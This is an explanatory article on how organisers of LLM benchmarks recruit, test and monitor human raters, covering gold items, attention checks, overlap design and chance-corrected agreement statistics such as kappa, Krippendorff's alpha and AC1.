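# Monitoring the quality of human raters in LLM benchmarks

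## What human raters do in an LLM benchmark and how their work goes wrong

A benchmark is a procedure for scoring and comparing large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In some benchmarks, a program checks the model's answer against a stored key or runs the code the model wrote. But many tasks, such as writing a legal memo or explaining inflation, have no answer key, so the organisers ask people whether a memo is good or which of two explanations is more helpful.

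A rater is anyone who judges model outputs, also called a voter, annotator, grader or evaluator. A benchmark's pool is all of its raters. Each thing they judge is an item, such as a single answer or a pair of answers to the same prompt. The published score depends on the pool as well as the models. Rater monitoring means checking that a difference in scores comes from the models.

### Who the raters are

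The largest pools of raters are open to the public. Arena, which began as a Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena, lets any visitor type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in the first nine months, or fewer than three per person. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on its text leaderboard alone. The organiser knows very little about the voters. Chiang and colleagues told users apart by IP address and expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers. According to Arena's *FAQ*, visitors may vote as often as they like. Outsiders know even less, because the released votes carry no voter identity, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out. The lack of identifying information and the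 small number of votes per person make these raters hard to monitor, because most ways of judging a rater need a history of that rater's work.

Crowd platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk pay people for short tasks and keep a record of each worker. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who all work at Prolific, recruited 23,404 people through the platform and paid them £9 an hour. They knew each participant's age group, ethnicity and political affiliation, so they could show that a model's rank shifted by 2.8 places on average between age groups. An organiser can also select workers by their record. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) describes a dataset about how long everyday events last. The researchers admitted only workers whose past clients had approved more than 95% of their work, and required them to spend at least five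 seconds on each task. Approval by past clients is weak evidence of skill at a new task, and the researchers still had to remove unreliable responses afterwards.

Agencies recruit contractors, check their backgrounds and pay them. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes Mercor, an agency that places doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies to teach and grade models. A Chinese-language news feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a contractor under the pseudonym Katya. An AI interviewed her for Mercor, and she then signed a contract, accepted a background check and installed monitoring software. Managers referred to the company behind her first project only as "the client". One of her jobs was to rate chatbot conversations against a set of criteria. The introductory call began 45 minutes after she signed, on a Sunday evening, and she worked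 until she had to sleep. This is one person's story, and it concerns a company that sells training data, but it shows that an agency can know a great deal about a rater and still give her working conditions in which she is likely to judge while tired.

Scale AI's SEAL Showdown leaderboard combines two of these arrangements. The voters come from Scale AI's own network of contributors, so the company knows their country, profession and age, but they vote without pay, as Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reported.

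Domain experts are the most expensive raters. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks in 44 occupations. The professionals who wrote the tasks needed at least four years' experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI then recruited additional experts in each occupation to do the grading, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The organiser of such a pool knows each rater well but sees few judgements from each.

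### From one rating to a model's score

In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better one. Chiang and colleagues chose this form because they saw no way to hold thousands of strangers to one grading standard. A harsh voter is harsh on both answers, so the harshness mostly cancels. But a win does not show whether either answer was good, so Arena also offers two other buttons, "tie" and "both are bad". In the votes studied in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 18.7% were "tie" and 17.0% were "both are bad", so more than a third had no winner. Analysts differ over how to treat these votes. Some count a tie as half a win for each side, and others drop it.

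With a numerical scale, raters mark each item, often from 1 to 5, on one or more qualities. The organiser averages the marks across raters and then across items. A rater's private standard does affect this score, since one person may give a 3 where another would give a 4.

A rubric splits the judgement into separate criteria that an answer passes or fails. Raters can agree almost perfectly when the criteria are factual. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks whose rubrics specify things like computed values and required fields, pairs of human experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. The GDPval experts, who chose between whole pieces of work, agreed 71% of the time. They also had to weigh style, structure and relevance, so their lower agreement doesn't show that they were worse graders.

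Marking error spans is a method from translation evaluation. The rater highlights each faulty stretch of text and records the error's type and severity, and the organiser turns the marks into a score. Careful marking is slow. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of translation evaluators, reports a median of 14 minutes per segment for professional translators and 5 minutes for assessors who had the same training materials but had not passed the selection test.

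Whatever form the ratings take, the organiser discards those that fail some filter, combines the remaining ratings of each item, and then combines the items into one score per model. In GDPval, a simple case, OpenAI collected three answers from each model for each of 220 tasks. Three experts compared each answer with a human professional's work, giving nine comparisons per model per task. A model's headline score is the share of these comparisons that it won or tied.

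Benchmarks can rank many models by converting pairwise votes into ratings. A Bradley–Terry rating gives each model a number, chosen so that the difference between two models' numbers best predicts how often one beats the other across all the votes. An Elo rating, borrowed from chess, uses the same kind of scale but adjusts the two models' numbers after every vote. Arena stopped using Elo because Bradley–Terry gives better statistical estimates.

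### The ways ratings fail

Carelessness is the simplest failure. The rater does not read, or clicks whatever is nearest. An attention check exposes this with an item that anyone who reads it will get right, so a wrong answer points to inattention rather than a lack of skill. Very short working times are another sign. Petrova and colleagues used a small LLM to monitor the conversations for one-word messages, repeated pasting and other signs of disengagement. They removed anyone who collected three warnings, which was less than 1.6% of the sample. This figure covers only effort in the conversation, so it does not count participants who chatted diligently and then voted at random.

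A rater who lacks skill reads carefully but still judges wrongly. To detect this, the organiser can mix unmarked gold items, which have trusted answers fixed in advance, into the normal work and measure the rater's accuracy on them. Where no trusted answer exists, the organiser can ask better-qualified people to judge the same items. Chiang and colleagues gave 160 Arena comparisons to Berkeley graduate students, who checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each. The students agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed the gap mostly to voters overlooking factual errors.

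Severity is a rater's steady tendency to score lower or higher than others on the same items. A severe rater may still be attentive, skilled and perfectly consistent. Severity distorts the comparison between models when strict raters happen to see more of one model's answers than another's. To detect it, an organiser compares each rater's average score with those of others who scored the same items, so some items must go to more than one rater.

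Drift is a change over time in how a rater, or a whole pool, judges the same material. It happens when raters get tired, learn the models' habits, or come to expect more. Only unchanged items can show whether the raters or the models have changed, so organisers have raters judge the same anchor items in each period. Arena's open voting has no anchor items, so *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* infers from other evidence that voters' rising standards explain part of the growth in "both are bad" votes.

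Some dishonest raters want a particular result, and others pass off other work as their own judgement. The second kind of dishonesty, substitution, now usually means handing the task to a chatbot. In *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, Schwartz (2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that some people OpenAI hired to rate answers had used AI to do it. The indicators of dishonesty are signs of AI use in the written justifications and the anomaly rate, the share of raters or ratings flagged as not fitting the normal pattern. Arena, for instance, has tested whether votes from one IP address fit the votes others cast on the same pairs of models. A flag is a reason to look more closely and does not prove cheating.

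Several of these failures involve disagreement between raters, which organisers usually express as chance-corrected agreement, a measure of how much more often raters agree than they would by guessing at their usual rates. Raters can also disagree when nothing is wrong. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) gave four committed computer science students unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the students' agreement never exceeded 0.28. An organiser can't tell a careless vote on such a question from a sincere one. The organiser can send the disputed item to adjudication, where another rater, usually a more expert one, makes the final judgement, but a matter of taste may have no correct answer for the expert to find.

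### Random votes and shared bias

How much harm a failure does depends on whether the errors point in the same direction. Suppose model A truly beats model B in 60% of comparisons, in the sense that attentive raters prefer its answer that often, and suppose that 20% of the votes are random. The attentive 80% still favour A at the true rate, while the random votes split evenly:

0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.58

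The measured win rate is therefore 58%. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point gap means 10-to-1 odds of winning, so the gap between two models is 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)), where p is the win rate. A win rate of 60% gives a gap of about 70 points, and 58% gives about 56.

Fourteen points is more than half the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026, which was 26 points (1,527 against 1,501). But evenly spread random votes shrink smaller gaps by fewer points, so a true gap of 26 would shrink by only about 5 points, to 21. The order stays the same on average, but the organiser needs nearly 60% more votes to tell A from B with the same confidence. Collecting more votes reduces the scatter but doesn't restore the missing two percentage points.

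When each model has few votes, the random variation that bad votes add to the scores can matter more than how much they narrow the gaps between models. Zhao and colleagues took a public set of 55,000 Arena votes, replaced 10% of them with random ones and tracked the ranks of three models. One rose five places, one fell five and the third did not move. The three together appeared in less than a tenth of the data, so their ranks depended on relatively few votes.

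If the same 20% of voters in the worked example vote against A every time, A's win rate falls to 0.8 × 0.60, or 48%, and B moves ahead by about 14 points. A and B tie when one vote in six is hostile. Collecting more votes does not help if the hostile share stays the same; it only makes the organiser more confident in the wrong order. When Zhao and colleagues gave 10% of the votes to a target model, each of the three models they targeted climbed at least four places. Attackers may need far fewer votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) cites an attack in which a few hundred planted votes, among 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the Arena ranking.

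Raters can make the same errors without coordinating, because they may share a taste. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 votes on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after they controlled for which model wrote it and for other formatting. When they adjusted the ranking for formatting, length and language together, 36 of 116 models moved by ten places or more. These preferences may not be a bias, since a longer or better laid-out answer may really be more useful, and the adjusted ranking was not a better measure of capability. But if they are, agreement statistics will not reveal it, because raters who share a taste agree with each other. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, illustrates the general point with a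 thermometer that gives consistent but wrong readings because it always reads two degrees too high.

### Why human ratings matter when models do the grading

LLM judges, which are models that score other models' answers, now do much of the grading at a fraction of the cost of a person. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* how developers have mostly correlated the judges' scores with human ratings to show that the judges can be trusted. Errors in the human ratings therefore carry over into benchmarks that no person grades. Zhao and colleagues list four popular automatic benchmarks, including AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, whose developers cite a high correlation with Arena votes as evidence that the benchmarks work.

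The rate at which human raters agree with each other also serves as the ceiling for judging automated graders. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with each other. For *MKA*, the corresponding figures are 96.2% and 99.8%. Careless raters would make an automated grader look better in this comparison, because random human error affects both sets of ratings when two people are compared but only one set when a person is compared with a model.

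The choice of rater pool can matter more than any of this. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had each scored from 1 to 5. The same LLM judge correlated 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd. Any one crowd worker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowd workers were not guessing. But differences between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries explained only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's scores, no more than chance would produce, compared with 27% for the experts. Part of the gap between the panels may come from the procedure, because the experts saw one another's first-round scores before their second round, and Narayanan does not argue that either panel is right. A developer who had ratings from only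 one panel would probably have adopted or rejected this judge depending on which panel it was.

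## Setting up the checks before rating begins

Most checks on raters depend on data that the organiser has to plan for. The organiser needs some items judged by more than one rater to measure agreement, and needs gold items to estimate accuracy without paying for more judgements. Organisers usually prepare an entry test, a training round, gold items, attention checks, a plan for overlap, anchor items and a log, in that order.

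Many teams skip most of these checks. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) surveys how research papers use human raters to evaluate long generated texts. Only 22% of the papers described any procedure to ensure rating quality, and only 6% filtered the ratings, for instance with attention checks.

### Entry tests and training

In an entry test, candidates judge items with known answers before any of their ratings count. The items should resemble the real work, since someone good at spotting grammatical errors may be poor at checking a legal argument. *Towards Fine-Grained Information* (2023), a study of translation errors, put every candidate through a training programme and a 100-item exam, and rejected anyone who scored below 95%. On an exam that long, a candidate whose true accuracy is 90% has about a 6% chance of passing.

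The test should cover skill as well as attention. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a project that labelled German TikTok comments for hate speech to produce training data, not to evaluate a model. The researchers tested eight candidates and kept six. One of the two they excluded had passed the attention checks but agreed with the other candidates only slightly more often than chance on one of the two questions, a problem that attention checks alone would have missed. The other had failed one of three attention checks, which put them below the 80% bar. This second exclusion is less well justified, because an 80% bar on three checks requires a perfect score, and an attentive person who slips on one check in ten would fall short 27% of the time.

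Pass rates among crowd workers can be far lower. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), the researchers filtered participants beforehand, ran several pilots and paid a bonus for passing an attention check. They designed the check to be simple and visible, and two LLMs passed it, but only 24% of the crowd workers did. After spending almost £800, the researchers concluded that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks that combine long inputs with subjective judgement. At that pass rate, an organiser who wants 50 raters has to recruit about 210. A small pilot is the only way to learn the pass rate for a particular task, because the rate depends so much on the test and the pool.

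In training, unlike in testing, raters learn the right answer and the reason for it straight away. The organiser can also use this round to find faults in the instructions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a large collection of human preferences, gathered mainly for training models, in which 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase were attention tests. The team tracked individual raters and "queues" of 500 raters who shared a country and language. If a whole queue does badly, the cause is more likely to be the translated instructions than careless raters. The team mostly responded to poor work with more guidance, but it also removed more than 350 raters who failed several checks.

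### Making gold items

The usual way to make a gold item is to have several experts judge it independently and keep it only if they agree. The experts should come from outside the rater pool, because an error that the pool shares would otherwise become the official answer. Some tools do build gold items from ordinary raters' work. The annotation tool Potato, according to its *Quality Control Features* documentation, has an option to turn an item into gold once at least three raters have judged it and all agree. Potato doesn't grade those raters on the new item, since it would be checking them against their own answers, and it doesn't count AI raters' votes.

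Another approach is to use unambiguous cases. The *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), a training dataset, included two recordings in each set of tasks that studio directors had chosen because any attentive listener should recognise the emotion. Such easy items work as attention checks, but they can't separate a skilled rater from an average one. A better gold item for an LLM benchmark is hard but has a definite answer. Arena's voters, for example, tend to overlook factual errors, so a useful gold pair there would contain one polished answer with a checkable mistake and one plainer answer without it.

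The organiser can also introduce the mistake deliberately. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, took real machine translations and replaced part of the text with random words. "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." Each rater saw both versions within a run of 100 segments, and the organisers didn't need an expert to decide which version was worse.

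Raters did not score perfectly even on such obvious damage. One group, which highlighted errors and then gave an overall mark, scored the original above the damaged version in 86% of cases. The other group, professionals who also classified each error, did so in 78%. The first group highlighted the damaged words only 56% of the time, and the second 76%. These were paid translators, bilingual speakers and experienced evaluators, so an organiser who requires raters to catch every planted error will reject good ones. It is safer to give the gold items to a few trusted raters first and set the pass mark from their results.

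The same method works on LLM answers. The organiser can change a figure in a correct calculation or delete a necessary warning from medical advice. For *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in LLM judges, the researchers wrote answers that deserved a low rating on one quality. They removed raters who repeatedly failed these checks and had others redo the work. Average accuracy on the checks was above 97% in the final dataset, but this figure covers only the raters who were not removed.

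If raters start from existing judgements, the organiser also needs to know whether they simply accept them. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) had translation raters correct error marks left by an earlier rater or a machine, and planted false marks on text that no human had marked as wrong. The median rater left 8.8% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 13.5% in English–German, but one English–German rater left 78.8%. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) describes the opposite check, in which the researchers damaged a translation and left the damage out of the AI's suggested marks, so a rater who relies on the suggestions will miss it.

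### Ambiguous gold items and recognisable ones

An ambiguous gold item penalises a rater for a reasonable opinion. Suppose a test has 20 gold items and a pass mark of 16. A rater who is right 90% of the time fails it about 4% of the time. If five of the 20 items are matters of taste, on which a good rater matches the official answer only half the time, the same rater fails 36% of the time. The test then shrinks the pool of raters and also biases it, because those who pass are more likely to share the taste of whoever wrote the answers.

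The simplest remedy is to drop any item on which the experts disagree. On a numerical scale, the organiser can instead accept a range. *Play Favorites* collected three expert ratings of each gold item and counted any rating between the lowest and the highest as accurate. However, a wide range makes it too easy to pass by guessing. If the experts gave 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, a rater who clicks at random is right 60% of the time. The organiser should also track how often raters miss each gold item, which Potato displays on its dashboard. When raters who do well elsewhere keep missing the same item, the official answer is probably wrong.

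Gold items lose their value once raters share them or learn to recognise them. To hide them, the organiser draws them from the same prompts and models as the ordinary items, matches their length and formatting, and places them at random positions. Deliberately damaged text needs particular care, because a phrase like "squirrels tense" can reveal the check. Immediate feedback also reveals which items are gold, so the organiser gives feedback in the training round instead. To rotate the gold items, the organiser keeps a reserve much larger than any one rater will see, draws a different selection for each rater, and retires items after a fixed number of uses.

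### How many gold items a rater needs

A rater's score on a few gold items is mostly luck. The table gives the chance of making a wrong decision about each of two raters, one who is right 90% of the time and one who is right 60% of the time, assuming all gold items are equally difficult.

| Gold items | Pass mark | 90% rater fails | 60% rater passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 8% | 34% |
| 10 | 7 | 1% | 38% |
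| 20 | 16 | 4% | 5% |

The middle row matches the example settings in Potato's documentation, which evaluate a rater after ten gold items against a threshold of 70%. These settings rarely reject good raters but pass more than a third of the poor ones. With twenty items, both error rates are near 5%, but only because the two raters differ so much in accuracy. A rater with 80% accuracy passes the 20-item test 63% of the time, so a test this short can't reliably separate raters of similar accuracy.

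The errors matter more when poor raters are rare. In a pool of 900 good raters with 90% accuracy and 100 poor raters with 60% accuracy, the five-item test rejects about 73 good raters and 66 poor ones, so more than half of the people it removes are good raters. The 20-item test rejects about 39 good raters and 95 poor ones.

Gold items also use up rating time. If one item in ten is gold, a rater has to complete 200 items before the organiser has 20 gold results. Contractors can rate that many, but Arena's visitors each cast too few votes. In a pool like this, the organiser can use gold items to estimate the accuracy of the whole group, but not of each voter.

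In *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, Khan describes a working system of this kind for audio annotation, in which three hired workers transcribe and translate calls to a health hotline in Mozambique and extract facts from them. Each batch contains 30 recordings, including three hidden gold items, and a worker may complete two batches a day. A full-time worker therefore completes six gold items a day and reaches 20 on the fourth day. Each gold item receives a percentage score, which carries more information than the right-or-wrong score assumed in the table.

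A recording becomes gold when doctors, administrators or the most senior annotator have done all three tasks on it. The software saves a fixed copy of their answer when the recording enters a batch, so later edits can't change a score already given. The pass marks are 85% for transcription and 90% for translation and fact extraction, which Khan calls educated guesses. The software stores the current pass marks with every score, so raising a pass mark doesn't fail old work. Workers can also answer "no data", "wrong language" or "I'm unsure". Without those options, a worker who can't answer has to make something up, and others can't tell it from a real answer.

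### Attention checks

The most common attention check is an instruction placed inside the task. In *ConVAWG* (2026), where raters judged synthetic dialogues, they saw a message headed "ATTENTION CHECK" with an instruction to tick the box beside a quoted line. The researchers could exclude anyone who failed more than two of these checks. Such a check has only one right answer and takes almost no effort to write, but the label makes it easy to spot, so a rater can skim the dialogues and still follow the instruction. A check that places an obviously irrelevant answer in an ordinary comparison is harder to pass without reading.

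Checks can be frequent at first and less frequent once a rater has a track record. The TikTok project used about ten checks per 100 items in the entry test, five in the pilot and three in the main round, with at least two per rater in each phase. All six remaining raters passed every check in the main round.

The rule for failed checks should account for how many items a person has rated. The example settings for the annotation tool Potato insert a check after every ten items, warn a rater after two failures and block them after five. Someone who rates 1,000 items would face 100 checks and, with a 95% chance of passing each one, would have a 56% chance of being blocked. A much more careless rater who stopped after 40 items could not be blocked, because they would have faced only four checks. Using the failure rate over the last 20 or 30 checks would treat the two more fairly.

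### More items or more ratings per item

Overlap costs money, because every second opinion uses a rating that could have gone to a new item. For a model's average score, the new item is usually the better purchase. If there are N items and each receives k ratings, the error variance of the average is

(item variance) / N + (rating variance) / (N × k)

Item variance describes how much the model's true result differs from one item to the next, and rating variance describes how much raters differ on the same item. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is the square root of the total. Suppose that the item variance is 0.10 and the rating variance 0.15. Together they make 0.25, which is the variance of a win-or-lose vote between two evenly matched models. A budget of 2,000 ratings then gives:

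| Ratings per item | Items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.018 |

With five ratings per item, the organiser would need 5,200 ratings to match the precision of 2,000 items rated once each, because repeated ratings reduce only the second term of the formula, while new items reduce both.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that, in translation evaluation, rankings were consistently more stable when raters judged a set of documents once than when they judged half as many documents twice. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar result by Dorner and Hardt for large budgets, under particular assumptions about comparisons with two outcomes.

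When a benchmark needs an accurate human score for each item, adding ratings per item can help more than adding items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulated data to compare two models by how closely their outputs matched human judgements. When the researchers measured the average distance from the human score, more ratings per item worked better than more items, and even with 1,000 items they needed at least 25 raters to show a significant difference. When they counted the items on which each model came closer, more items worked better.

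*PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings made by LLMs, also needed a dependable score for each drawing. Its designers used the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average of k ratings from the reliability r of a single one:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the drawings. The designers' target was 0.75. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.20, reaching that target takes 12 ratings, and they collected 12 per question for each drawing.

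The number of raters matters too, even with one rating per item. The simple formula assumes that errors on different items are independent, but a rater's liking for one model's style affects every item they judge. The fuller version in the textbook from Stanford AIMS Lab therefore adds a term for how much raters vary in their leaning towards particular models, divided by the number of raters. If that leaning typically moves a rater's results by ten percentage points, it alone contributes a standard error of 4.5 points with five raters and one point with 100, however many items they judge.

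### Assigning the overlap

For most leaderboards, then, the purpose of overlap is to monitor the raters, and only a subset of items needs it. This reduces precision only slightly. If 1,700 of the 2,000 ratings above go to items judged once and the other 300 go to 100 items judged by three raters each, the standard error rises from 0.0112 to 0.0117. With ten raters doing 200 ratings each, every rater would have 30 items in common with others. With even fewer shared items, it would be hard to assess any one rater, since an agreement rate of 70% measured on 20 items has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

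The overlap must link all the raters, directly or through others, so that the organiser can later tell strict raters from weak answers. If six raters were split into two fixed teams of three, no item would link the teams, even though every item could have three ratings. One solution is a ring, in which Ana shares some items with Ben, Ben shares others with Chloe, and so on until the sixth rater shares some with Ana. If one person leaves, the other five are still linked. In a large pool, the organiser can draw the raters for each overlap item at random and have a program check that no group is cut off.

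Raters can be compared most directly when they all judge the same block of items. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 round of WMT, an annual contest for translation systems, dropped the embedded quality checks of earlier years because of their cost and low reliability. Instead, every rater of a language completed the same "control task" once, which let the organisers model each rater's bias and reliability. Tasks lasted about an hour, so a pool of 40 raters would spend 40 hours on one hour's worth of material. The ring takes less rating time, but it compares distant raters only through a chain of other raters, and the uncertainty grows with each link.

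Each rater also needs to rate every model equally often, so that the rater's severity affects all models alike. The organiser can prepare each rater's list in advance and keep a few spare lists in case people drop out.

### Anchor items and the log

The organiser should choose the anchor items before the first rating, so that ratings from the first period can serve as a baseline. Unlike gold items, anchor items don't need a right answer. They should include answers ranging from weak to strong. The organiser should store them exactly as raters see them, including the instructions, the formatting and the order of the two answers.

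The log should record the following for every rating:

- a permanent code for the rater, the item and the batch
- the models involved and which answer appeared on which side
- the version of the instructions and of the rating screen
- when the item appeared, when the rater submitted the answer, and any changes in between
- the original rating, even if a filter later removes it, and any written reason
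- whether the item was gold, an attention check, an overlap item or an anchor item.

Total time per item is easy to misread. The translators in the *Error Span Annotation* study took breaks of several minutes to several hours, which made their speed hard to estimate. A log of raters' individual actions shows when they paused. Potato measures response times on its own server rather than relying on the times reported by the rater's browser.

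### What evaluation tools build in

Software now handles much of this preparation. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) present a free platform for human evaluation, mainly of translation, and argue that researchers skip human raters partly because older tools take work to set up. They judged that 81 translation papers from three 2025 conferences needed human evaluation, but 55 of those papers had none.

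In Pearmut, the organiser can attach a rule to any item, for example that a certain error must be marked or that one answer must score above a deliberately bad one. If the item is part of a tutorial, a rater who breaks the rule sees a warning and can't move on until the answer is right. If it is an attention check, Pearmut records the result without telling the rater. Raters who pass enough checks receive an acceptance code to submit to the crowd platform, and the rest receive a rejection code. A dashboard shows each rater's progress, time and success on the checks. The provisional model rankings are behind a separate button, so that organisers are less likely to make decisions mid-campaign that favour one result.

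Pearmut offers three ways to assign work, which affect what the organiser can monitor. Fixed lists for each rater give the most control over overlap and balance, but they cause trouble when somebody drops out. A single shared queue is simpler and faster, but it hands out unrated items at random, so two raters judge the same item only occasionally and by accident, and each rater may not see a balanced mix of models. The third mode finds the best model sooner by giving more ratings to the models that are currently ahead, but Zouhar and Kocmi warn that this imbalance means the dashboard's significance tests are not strictly valid. Fixed lists are the safest choice when the organiser has to monitor raters.

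## Measuring agreement between raters

Overlap items give the organiser two or more independent judgements of the same answer. The simplest way to compare them is to count matches. Two raters who give the same verdict on 92 of 100 answers have a percent agreement of 92%. This figure is hard to interpret because raters who never read the answers would also agree some of the time. On average, two people who toss coins agree on half of pass-or-fail verdicts, and two people who each pass 94% of answers at random agree on 89%.

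Statisticians therefore correct for chance. Most of their statistics have the form

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

so perfect agreement gives 1 and agreement at the expected level gives 0. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, point out that nobody can observe the expected agreement. It follows from a model of how raters would behave if the answers had no influence on them, and each statistic uses its own model.

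### Different statistics for the same 92%

Suppose two raters judge 100 answers, and most of the answers are good. They then judge another 100, about half of which are good.

| | Mostly good answers | Evenly mixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 90 | 46 |
| Both fail | 2 | 46 |
| Only the first rater passes | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second rater passes | 4 | 4 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
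| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

For Cohen's kappa, the expected agreement is how often the raters would agree if each guessed at random while keeping their usual pass rate. In the first set, each rater passes 94 answers and fails 6, so the expected agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887. With an observed agreement of 0.92, kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. In the second set, each rater passes half the answers, so the expected agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.84.

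Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. In the first set, the raters disagree on 8% of the answers, and two verdicts drawn at random from all 200 would differ 11.3% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.08 / 0.113, again 0.29.

The statistician Kilem Gwet thought that kappa's low values in such cases came from a poor formula for chance agreement. When there are two possible verdicts, his AC1 uses an expected agreement of 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average pass rate. Here that is 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or 0.91. As the average pass rate approaches 1, kappa's expected agreement approaches 1 and AC1's approaches 0. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, AC1's expected agreement stays at or below 0.5 even with more categories.

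The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which answers should fail, though many writers call it a paradox. Each rater failed six answers in the first set, but only two were the same. When one rater failed an answer, the other did so only a third of the time, compared with 92% of the time in the second set. A kappa of 0.29 is a fair warning if the benchmark is meant to find bad answers, but the disagreements matter much less if it is meant to estimate the pass rate, which both raters put at 94%.

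AC1 has the opposite weakness, because it can be high even when raters agree only by chance. Two raters who each pass 94% of answers at random have a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.87. The raters in the example, who did read the answers, have an AC1 only 0.04 higher.

*BanTMedQA* (Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of medical questions from Bangladesh. Two doctors each checked the same 2,000 reference answers, which another doctor had written. They agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of −0.011 and an AC1 of 0.894. Because 95% of the ratings were favourable, the paper calls kappa uninformative and reports AC1 beside it as the stable figure. But if each doctor had rejected 5% of the answers at random, AC1 would have been 0.895, and both doctors would have rejected the same answer about five times. They actually did so four times. The answers may well be good, since the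 doctors approved nearly all of them, but the ratings are no evidence that two doctors could recognise the same bad answer.

### Many raters, missing ratings and ordered scales

The choice of statistic also depends on the number of raters, the gaps in the data and the type of scale. The table draws mainly on the survey of statistics in *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026).

| Data | Suitable statistic |
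|---|---|
| Two raters, unordered categories, no gaps | Cohen's kappa |
| Two raters, ordered scale, no gaps | Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses |
| Several raters, unordered categories, equal numbers of ratings per item | Fleiss' kappa |
| Any number of raters, any scale, missing ratings | Krippendorff's alpha |
| One verdict far more common than the rest | AC1 (AC2 for ordered scales), next to kappa or alpha |
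| Marked error spans | Share of spans or characters that two raters both marked |

Krippendorff's alpha is the usual choice for a benchmark, because few organisers can have everyone rate everything. It also lets the organiser decide how much each disagreement counts. Suppose three raters score four answers from 1 to 5, with two ratings missing:

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
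| Answer 2 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Answer 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Answer 4 | 3 | – | 3 |

If any difference counts as a full disagreement, the observed disagreement is 0.60. Two ratings drawn at random from all ten would differ 84% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.60 / 0.84, or 0.29. This makes the raters look very unreliable, although they never differ by more than one point on the same answer. If disagreement is the squared difference between two scores, the observed value is still 0.60, because every difference is one point. The expected value rises to 3.2, since random pairs such as 1 and 5 can be far apart, and alpha becomes 0.81. The squared version is the right one for a scale of this kind. Four answers are too few for a real estimate, but the two versions differ in the same way in large datasets.

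For pairwise choices, the organiser should record which model the rater preferred, not which side of the screen it was on, because raters may see the two answers in opposite orders. A tie lies between the two possible wins, so the organiser can treat the verdicts as a three-point scale. Extreme skew is rarer in pairwise verdicts than in pass-or-fail grades, except when one model wins nearly every time.

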